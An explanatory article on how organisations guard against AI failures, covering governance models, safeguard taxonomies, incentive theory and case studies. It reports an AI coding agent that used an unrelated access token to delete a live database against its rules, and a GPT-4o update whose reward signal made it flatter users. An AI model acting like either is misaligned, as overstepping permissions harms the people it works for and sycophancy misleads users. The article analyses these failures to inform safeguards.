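# Organisational safeguards against AI failures: people and culture, routines and processes, technical practices and tools

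## What are these safeguards, and why group them as people, processes and tools?

Organisational safeguards against AI failures are the measures a company, public agency or other body uses to prevent, detect or correct harm from the artificial intelligence systems it builds or uses. They include bonus schemes, staff training, approval committees, audits and software that tracks a live system's errors. They matter most around deployment, when an organisation puts a system to use where its outputs or actions affect people, such as loan applicants, patients or welfare recipients. Laws and regulators set limits, but the organisation usually decides what the system is for, who checks it and who may switch it off.

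Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, sort these safeguards into three groups. People and culture covers incentives, skills and participation. Routines and processes are steps set in advance, such as audits and checklists. Technical practices and tools apply to the software and the engineering work around it. The authors wrote for boards and managers on behalf of Australia's Gradient Institute, with support from the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body. They were considering automated decisions common at the time, such as credit scoring, insurance pricing and ranking job applicants. Their argument for the safeguards starts with what happens to managers' authority when a machine takes over a decision.

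### From loan officers to a learned model

A bank might use machine learning to decide which loan applications to approve. It has card transactions and credit histories for past customers, and it knows who repaid. Developers run a machine-learning algorithm on these records. The algorithm finds the spending patterns that went with repayment or default and produces a second algorithm, the model, which uses a new applicant's transactions to compute the probability that they will repay. The bank then adds a decision rule to serve an objective such as long-run profit. In the simplest case, the rule is a cut-off probability above which the bank lends.

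Before the change, authority in the bank passed from person to person. The board set strategy and broad policy. Management turned these into business objectives and detailed lending rules. Front-line staff applied the rules and had discretion in cases the rules didn't cover or left unclear. The board could choose a poor strategy, management could write a bad rule, or a loan officer could ignore a good rule or use discretion badly.

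After the change, the board and management remain at the top of the chain, but management now instructs developers, who translate the objective into mathematics and supply the data. The machine then derives the lending rules from the data and applies them, so nobody in the bank writes the rule that turns down a particular applicant.

Caetano and colleagues use "control" for managers' powers of delegation and instruction, and "control gap" for a loss of those powers. One cause is that managers rarely state objectives as precisely as an optimising system needs, because human staff fill in the rest from common sense. A grocer who asks a marketing system to maximise sales may get a campaign only for unhealthy food, since nobody thought to rule that out. Another cause is that managers may know too little about the technology to brief the developers, while the developers have usually spent no time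 with customers and may misread a lender's jargon. Automation also removes the discretion that staff exercised. A loan officer who sees an implausible income on a form asks about it, but an automated system will approve or refuse the loan because of a typing error unless someone has built in a check.

A monitoring gap arises when managers lose the ability to see what decisions are made in their name. An auditor can ask a loan officer why she refused an applicant and get some kind of answer, but a model's learned rules may be unreadable, and it may leave no record of reasons that the auditor could follow. Complaints may also take longer to reach managers, since front-line staff deal with unhappy customers directly and a scoring system does not. Unnoticed errors also do more harm, because a single error in the model can affect every customer at once, while a careless loan officer can mishandle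 only a limited number of files.

The older bank was not necessarily a good one. Caetano and colleagues concede that human decisions are often biased and inconsistent, and that an organisation that never measures them may not know how good they are. But the bank's habits of instruction and inspection developed around people, and people no longer carry out one of the steps.

### Three lines of defence

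To catch bad decisions, most large firms already use what risk managers call the three lines of defence. The business unit serves customers and manages the risks of doing so. A separate risk and compliance function advises on the rules, checks that staff follow them and reviews how they use discretion. Internal audit reports directly to the board and gives it an independent view of what management is doing.

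The origins of the arrangement are unclear, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and describes how it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of the respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted it, although the big companies did seem to have internal audit functions. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, dropped "of Defense" from the model's name in 2020, reasoning that decisions about risk are also about seizing opportunities, according to *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020). Its July 2026 revision keeps the core structure, as Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its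 Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

Machine-made rules create a different problem for each line. Managers in the business unit are responsible for a process whose rules they did not write and may be unable to read. Compliance staff usually check whether conduct follows the rulebook, but a model always follows its own rules, so this check finds no violations even when the rules are bad, and there is no discretion left to review. Internal auditors usually interview people and sample files, but they cannot interview a model, and a sample of last year's decisions is a poor guide to its current accuracy, which falls as borrowers' circumstances diverge from those in its training data.

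Evidence of these difficulties has since come from APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds. It examined a selection of large firms in late 2025, when many firms were trialling or introducing AI in areas such as loan processing. Many boards were still acquiring the technical literacy to challenge management, and APRA saw too much reliance on vendors' presentations. Many risk and internal audit functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. Firms leaned on one-off and sample-based checks, and few validated or monitored their models continuously. APRA's letter is not a controlled study and gives no counts of firms, but it describes in practice much of what Caetano and colleagues had argued from principle. When it announced the findings, APRA told firms to close the gaps between the technology's power and "their ability to monitor and control it".

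The three lines had known weaknesses before AI put them under strain. Critics whom Schuett cites point out that business units have often had more to gain from profit than from caution, and that risk staff can be too close to the people they oversee and may lack the expertise to challenge them. Risk staff may also not realise that they see only what the business unit chooses to show them. When there are several layers of checking, the people in each can assume that those in another are watching. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence is thin and concerns only internal audit. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones.

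### Three kinds of failure and twelve measures

Caetano and colleagues list twelve risks that follow from the two gaps and sort them into three kinds of failure.

- **Legitimacy:** the organisation uses its power unlawfully or in a way the public will not accept. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts on the strength of data-matching alone.
- **Design:** the goal is acceptable, but developers translate it badly into the quantity that the system optimises. One US health algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so passed over Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it selected.
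- **Execution:** goal and design may both be sound, and the system still fails in operation. In January 2016 a faulty update to Google's Nest thermostats drained their batteries and left users without heating in winter.

The measures are grouped as people, processes and tools because each group works differently. The paper argues that organisations will hold people responsible for AI failures, and that the gaps come partly from people's skills and motives, so those are worth changing. Routines give managers a default, so they don't have to invent a monitoring plan for every new system. Tools complement both, since a willing manager with a good procedure still achieves little if the system's effects are invisible. The grouping also helps executives, compliance staff and engineers find the part of the work that falls to them.

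The authors describe their list as a mix of preventative, detective and corrective measures but don't say which is which, so the labels in the table are based on how each measure works. The gap given for each measure is the one the authors name or, if they name none, the one underlying the risks that the measure addresses.

| Group | Measure | What it involves | Mainly | Gap it narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
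| People and culture | Appropriate incentives | Performance reviews, targets and bonuses that reward care as well as profit; keeping heavily conflicted people out of key design decisions | Prevents | Control |
| People and culture | Training | Teaching developers, system owners, review committees and directors about ethics, governance and the limits of AI | Prevents | Both |
| People and culture | Stakeholder engagement and co-design | Consultations, community juries, workshops and prototype tests with people the system may affect | Prevents | Both |
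| People and culture | Role-taking | Structured exercises in seeing the system from other people's position, with members of marginalised groups in the lead | Prevents | Both |
| Routines and processes | Roles and routines to support accountable persons | Naming the manager who answers for outcomes; a specialist AI risk team; a governance committee with a charter and escalation rules | Prevents | Both |
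| Routines and processes | Independent technical audits | Review of design and operation by people who did not build the system; red-teaming, in which a separate team tries to break it | Detects | Monitoring |
| Routines and processes | Buyer beware | Holding purchased systems to the in-house standard; contract terms on reporting and fixing faults | Prevents | Both |
| Routines and processes | Pre-emptive contestability | Showing people the data and the provisional decision so that they can point out mistakes before it takes effect | Corrects | Control |
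| Routines and processes | Questionnaires and checklists | Standard prompts for spotting possible harms, perhaps compulsory before release | Prevents | Both |
| Technical practices and tools | Dashboards and control panels | Live displays of the system's effects; settings that turn a manager's preferred trade-off into model parameters | Detects | Both |
| Technical practices and tools | Technical documentation and transparent development | A central register of design decisions, objectives, constraints and performance measures; some disclosure to the public | Detects | Monitoring |
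| Technical practices and tools | Explainable AI | Methods that show which factors drove a decision | Detects | Both |

The accountable person is normally whoever had the power to delegate the decision, which in the bank example is a lending manager, not the developer or the software vendor. A control panel would let that manager compare several balances between revenue and fairness and pick one, and the software would convert the choice into the model's settings. An example of contestability is the case of a motorist who was fined because a camera system misread the text on someone else's T-shirt as the car's number plate. The notice included the photographs, and the motorist got the fine cancelled by phone before paying it.

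All four measures for people and culture prevent failures, and all three tools mainly detect them, although a control panel also lets a manager steer the system. Only contestability mainly corrects failures, and it depends on the affected person noticing the error. The tools inform people, who must then act. None of them automatically blocks a bad output, limits what a system can reach or returns the system to an earlier version. Caetano and colleagues discuss hard limits, such as a cap on the unhealthy food that a marketing system may promote, but only when explaining the risks, and they don't include such limits among the twelve measures.

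### What the list rests on

The paper tests none of the twelve measures. Instead, it pairs past failures with measures that might have caught them. For instance, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist abuse on Twitter, and the paper suggests that monitoring for such behaviour may have let staff withdraw it sooner. That is plausible, but a case chosen because it went wrong cannot show how often the same measure would fail elsewhere, or what it would cost. The closest the paper comes to experimental support is research indicating that members of majority groups can get better at role-taking through structured work led by marginalised people. It remains an assumption that improving this skill would lead to fewer harmful deployments.

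They also decline to rank the risks, reasoning that a risk that is irrelevant in one setting can be critical in another, and that an organisation's own leaders know best which is which. But they also report, from conversations with risk and compliance practitioners, that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk, so the leaders who know most about a system may have the most to gain from playing down its dangers. They are firm, however, that an organisation should ask whether to use AI for a task at all before asking how to use it, and they supply two questionnaires to help.

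Some of the borders between the groups are arbitrary. Documentation counts as a tool, though keeping a register is as much a routine as filling in a checklist. Accountability counts as a process, but the authors observe that it works through sanctions, which are negative incentives, and incentives belong to people and culture. Red-teaming appears under audits, though it is often highly technical. Any claim that one group does more good than another therefore depends partly on which measures were assigned to each group.

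### Other ways to sort the same measures

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) arranged a much larger collection of safeguards differently. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, they extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published from 2023 to 2025, which dealt mainly with organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose systems. They tried sorting the measures by stage of risk management, by responsible actor and by risk, but chose to combine the life cycle of an AI system with the distinction between technical and human targets because that structure accommodated the most measures. The four resulting categories, divided into 23 subcategories, are operational processes (295 measures, 36%), governance and oversight (248, 30%), transparency and accountability (171, 21%), and technical and security measures (101, 12%).

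This scheme spreads the measures on the 2022 list across several categories. Audits fall under operational processes, and governance committees fall under oversight. Documentation, which the 2022 list groups with technical measures, falls under transparency, as does contestability, which is treated as a form of user recourse. The technical category includes access restrictions on model files, filters on inputs and outputs, and training methods that align a model with human values. None of the twelve measures from 2022 closely matches any of these.

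The taxonomy has no category for people and culture. Sixteen measures fitted no category, including "company risk culture", "safety-first culture" and a programme of AI literacy training. Saeri and colleagues explain that broad conditions such as safety culture do not easily translate into discrete actions. The 13 documents do address people through some formal governance measures, with ten entries on whistleblower protection and eight on conflict-of-interest rules. Saeri and colleagues caution that the counts do not measure importance, and they did not assess whether any measure works. Still, a manager who used the taxonomy as a checklist could easily overlook culture and training, which the older grouping puts first.

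Risk managers often prefer to sort safeguards instead by what the organisation decides to do about a risk. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) matches measures to risks and labels each measure as avoidance, limitation, transference or acceptance. For example, a procedure for deactivating a failing system counts as avoidance, while warning users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk counts as transference. These labels show that an organisation can "treat" a risk by leaving it with someone else, which a grouping into people, processes and tools does not show. They are less useful for working out which department has to do the work.

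### General-purpose models and agents

Caetano and colleagues had in mind a model that does one job and learns it from relevant past records. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, usually comes from another company, and the bank steers it with written instructions. It then becomes normal for the bank to buy a model it can't see inside. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI and could see little of the models and training data further up the supply chain.

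An agent takes actions as well as answering questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), also from Gradient Institute, defines an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, take it with the tools available, observe the result and repeat. In a bank, an agent might request missing documents, query the applicant and enter the decision.

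The control gap is different with AI agents. In 2022 the worry was that machines were too rigid because they did exactly what their objectives specified. An agent interprets its instructions as it works, which brings back a kind of discretion, but managers cannot fully specify the limits of that discretion in advance. In Reid and colleagues' example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference. The chatbot passes a plain-text request to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The request is accurate and the assumption is usually right, but a structured form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

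Monitoring gets harder too. Agents can act faster than reviewers can read, so people asked to approve their actions can't keep up. Many copies of one agent carry the same flaw and fail together. Errors also arise in the exchanges between agents, and testing each agent alone will miss them. The threat of dismissal helps to keep staff careful but doesn't work on software. Reid and colleagues nonetheless think that much of ordinary management carries over, including narrow permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers. They sort their controls by function: those that prevent a failure, those that limit one under way, those that test whether other controls work, and the infrastructure of identities and logs on which the rest depend. They also record who can apply each control, because when agents from different firms interact, no single firm can control some of the failures.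 Much of this concerns future use, since in mid-2026 the companies they consulted rarely connected agents to one another by design.

Banking rules already divide along this line. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011, which Caetano and colleagues had cited as an example of guidance that identifies the potential for operational failure. The new guidance covers AI models only if they are neither generative nor agentic, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a large American bank's learned credit model but not an agent that handles the same loan application.

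## How do AI deployments go wrong inside organisations?

Whether a safeguard would have prevented a failure depends on what staff knew at the time and who had the power to stop the system. A public inquiry, a research team or the companies involved have published enough detail to examine both for five failures. They involved two Australian government departments, an American hospital, two chatbot developers and a small software firm whose database an AI agent deleted.

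### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office's income figures cover longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt, which the government introduced in 2015, spread that income evenly over the period and compared the fortnightly average with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system could treat the difference as undeclared income and raise a debt unless the person produced evidence against it.

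Suppose a woman is out of work and on benefits for half the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would wrongly calculate that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight when she truthfully reported earning nothing. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. It involved no machine learning, and any official could have found the flaw with a calculator, so the difficulty of monitoring unreadable rules cannot explain why the scheme ran for years.

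The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, set out the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 and did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, took its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the DHS compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 because the proposal was going forward without testing. Other public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the service.

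The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials during the preparation of the Cabinet submission, Information Age reported. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme, according to a statement by the member of parliament Kate Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). In September 2017, with the scheme's lawfulness in question, the DSS legal team sought advice to justify the averaging. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, found the in-house legal teams of both departments "compromised", according to Neilson's *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023).

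The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by APRA (2024). The government announced A$721 million in refunds that May, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

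*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also examined the outside bodies that might have ended the scheme sooner, including the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the tribunal that heard appeals. Collins had found that the scheme lacked a trial before launch. It did have legal review, which produced the right answer about five years before the scheme ended, but officials ignored that answer, and at least one of them misled colleagues who might have acted on it.

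### A health-risk score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so these organisations use commercial software to score patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records. The main comparison covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

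The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. Its predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white ones. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

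They then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same data, changing only what it predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The product's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

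The doctors who reviewed referrals corrected only a small part of the disparity. They saw patients one at a time, and the pattern was visible only across thousands of records. Testing the software's accuracy against its own target would not have revealed the problem, because the target was cost, which the software predicted well. Finding the disparity required comparing the score with patients' actual health, separately for each racial group. The developer, the hospital or an independent auditor could have made that comparison, but only outside researchers did, after the product was in wide use.

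### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a mix of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

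OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the model. Results from automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and users seemed to like the new model. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

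Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and they launched the model. OpenAI later wrote that this "was the wrong call" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

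The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in a short post soon afterwards, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It disclosed the testers' doubts, and its decision to launch despite them, only in the longer post of 2 May.

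That post also set out changes to the launch process. OpenAI would now treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one.

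The rollback worked, and the testers' concerns reached the people deciding on the launch, who overrode them. The tools included no test for sycophancy, and the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new reward signal had trained the model to win that kind of approval, so the model was likely to do well on the A/B test.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, written instructions that the developer supplies along with the user's message. Changing a few lines of the prompt can alter every reply at once, without retraining. In 2025 xAI traced three failures to such changes.

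In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, because anyone could inspect the prompt.

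In the early hours of 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that its review process for prompts "was circumvented in this incident". In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the company promised to publish the prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

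Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's home and assaulting him. According to a statement from xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers had updated code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, California time. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt. xAI ran experiments and traced the behaviour to a few of those lines, including one telling Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another telling it to match the tone of the post. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off on X.

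xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in August that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". Lim said that xAI ran extensive evaluations before any update and had since added more tests, according to Jewish Insider. There is reason to doubt that a bug fully explains the episode. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had deliberately changed its published prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), attributes the failure to an update that relaxed safety filters. In a letter that summer, lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

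If xAI's account is accurate, a single employee could change the live prompt in February without approval. By May the company had a review process, but its software still allowed someone to bypass it. xAI then promised checks on employees who edit the prompt, but in July the instructions came in through other code. The promised monitoring team, if it was in place by then, did not get the chatbot switched off until the following afternoon.

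### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day.

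The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then looked for an access token, a string of characters that authorises requests to another company's systems, and found one in an unrelated file. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

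The backups PocketOS relied on were stored in the same volume and seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Cursor's general instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane called the list a confession. It is some evidence of what the instructions contained, but much weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards and may not describe the process that led to the action.

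Railway's version differs in several respects. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company recovered all the data. It keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane had complained that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that sign-up did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but requests sent directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests.

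The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticised PocketOS for keeping such a token among its files. Crane had also relied on Railway's backups, although the host's documentation said that wiping a volume would delete them. A "buyer beware" check of the supplier might have caught that. Only written instructions protected the live data from the agent, and it did not follow them. A token limited to its purpose and a delay before deletion would have enforced those instructions, but neither was in place on the route the agent used.

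### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Before 2022, the annual figure stayed below 100. Editors add cases to earlier years as they learn of them, so the totals continue to change.

The number of reported incidents depends on how much organisations use AI, how often that use goes wrong, and how likely a failure is to become public and reach the database. Only the combined result is known. Suppose reported incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025 while the chance of a failure being reported stayed the same. Failures per use would have fallen by about 22% if AI use had doubled, but risen by about 29% if it had grown by a fifth. Press interest can also raise the count, because journalists who look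 harder for AI failures will find more of them.

Collecting cases automatically gives much higher numbers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news stories in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average of 326 a month is close to the AI Incident Database's total for a year. Human editors review each submission to the database, which improves the quality of its records, but Stanford HAI notes that they add cases slowly and that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent events. Automated entries can also be out of date. The monitor's machine-written entry for the PocketOS case, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

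Many of the recorded harms also have little to do with an organisation's safeguards for its own deployments. Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 include fraudsters who used deepfake videos to impersonate a Chinese actor and criminals who cloned the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. Each incident counts once, whether it affects one person or half a million. Ordinary errors inside firms, such as a lender's model wrongly refusing a few hundred applicants, may never enter the count, because neither the applicants nor the press will know about them.

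### What single cases can establish

Detailed cases are better than counts for working out how a failure happened. They can also show that having a safeguard is not enough. DSS had legal advice, OpenAI had expert testers and xAI had a review process by May 2025, so an auditor checking only whether these safeguards existed would have passed all three.

A case gives stronger evidence about a cause when someone can rerun it with one thing changed. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly did this when they changed the prediction target and kept the data, so their explanation is well supported. The PocketOS case has a natural comparison, because the same deletion made through Railway's website would have been reversible for 48 hours. But nobody can rerun Robodebt with bolder lawyers or more candid officials. Technical causes are therefore easier to prove than cultural ones, so counting only proven causes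 tends to overstate the importance of tools.

Accounts of these failures also depend on who gives them. Crane had reason to blame his suppliers, and xAI had reason to blame a bug rather than a deliberate change. OpenAI's posts are unusually frank, but the company chose what to disclose. Public inquiries can compel evidence, but even they leave disputes about responsibility. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found serious corrupt conduct by two of them but not by the other four (NACC, 2026). In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began, says the investigation cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet.

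Warnings look clearer in hindsight. Some of OpenAI's testers vaguely felt that something was off before a GPT-4o launch, even though nearly every measurement was favourable. Judging whether managers should act on such impressions requires knowing how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out to be harmless, and how often they had none about versions that caused trouble. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but published this information for only one launch. Its new policy of blocking releases on qualitative evidence may well be right, but one launch is too little evidence to estimate how often the policy would delay harmless releases.

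The failures that safeguards prevented are also missing, which can make a useful safeguard look worthless. Suppose 900 deployments go through an independent review and 2% of them fail, while another 100 go without review and 10% of them fail. The review cuts the risk of failure by four-fifths, but someone who studied only the 28 failures would find that 18 of them, nearly two-thirds, had passed it.

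## Do incentives and training change what people build and approve?

Organisations can reward people for being careful and train them in how to do it. Researchers can test either approach directly by giving a bonus or a course to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups do. Few such experiments have involved AI developers, so much of the evidence comes from economics, workplace safety and computer security.

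### Why a shipping bonus drives out checks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs consist of several tasks, and an employer can measure some much better than others. If pay depends on the measurable tasks, an employee with limited time has reason to neglect the rest. For example, software releases are easy to count, but the harm prevented by testing is hard to measure because the failures never happened.

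For example, a manager might have ten hours to spend on a new lending model. Each hour of work towards shipping it is worth 120 to the firm and earns the manager a bonus of 100. Checks are worth 150 an hour for the first four hours and nothing after that, and they earn no bonus. The firm would do best with six hours of shipping work and four of checks, which would create 6 × 120 + 4 × 150 = 1,320 in value. But the manager does best by spending all ten hours on shipping, which raises the bonus from 600 to 1,000 and reduces the value created to 1,200.

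The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *s* and *c* be the hours spent on shipping and checks, and *p* and *q* the bonus per hour for each. Suppose the manager finds both equally tiring, so the personal cost of working, *C*, depends only on total hours. The manager then chooses the hours that maximise

*ps* + *qc* − *C*(*s* + *c*).

Moving an hour from checks to shipping takes a worker no extra effort and adds *p* − *q* to the bonus, where *p* is the hourly rate for shipping and *q* the rate for checks. Unless the two rates are equal, the worker spends all their time on the better-paid task. If the firm can't measure checks, *q* is zero, and even a small shipping bonus makes the worker stop doing checks.

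In practice, some managers also run checks because they care about customers or fear blame. If that motive is worth *m* an hour to the manager, they will keep running checks as long as *q* + *m* is at least *p*. A manager who would have checked the model on a flat salary may therefore stop once the shipping bonus is large enough. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job well. The employer loses the extra effort that a bonus might bring, but a manager who gains nothing from favouring either task has little reason to resist an instruction to do both.

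OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had a similar cause, except that the easily counted thumbs-up ratings rewarded a model instead of a manager.

### Repairing the bonus

The obvious fix is to pay for checks, say 110 an hour for up to four hours. The manager then does the checks and earns 1,040 in total, and the firm keeps 280 after paying the bonus, up from 200. But the firm has to know that the checks took place, because a manager who logs four hours of checks and spends them on shipping collects 1,440 for work worth 1,200. Paying for each problem found would avoid that, but it would encourage people to report trivial ones.

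Employers can penalise managers for failures and let them decide how to prevent them. Suppose the four hours of checks are worth 600 because they cut the chance of a failure costing 30,000 by two percentage points. If the firm traces half of such failures to the manager responsible, skipping the checks raises the manager's chance of a penalty by one percentage point. The penalty would have to exceed 40,000 to outweigh the 400 the manager gains by skipping them. That is more than the failure costs and 40 times the manager's whole bonus, and few employers could collect it. It would also give the manager a strong reason to hide failures, which would make them harder to trace and require a still larger penalty.

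Caetano and colleagues put more weight on rewards. They suggest giving managers performance indicators that measure effects on customers, and making responsible AI practice a critical factor in system owners' annual reviews. They would also have firms record profit lost to a fairness constraint as an "investment in fairness", so that it doesn't look like poor performance. The loss may be smaller than managers expect, because a system can have several configurations that earn almost the same profit but treat people very differently. In that case, a modest reward may be enough to persuade managers to choose the fairer one.

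An organisation can set a target for customer harm without counting the hours spent on checks, but harm is often slow to appear and hard to detect. The patients passed over by the health-risk score had no way of knowing that they had been, so a target based on complaints would have missed them. Managers can also reduce the number of complaints by making it harder to complain.

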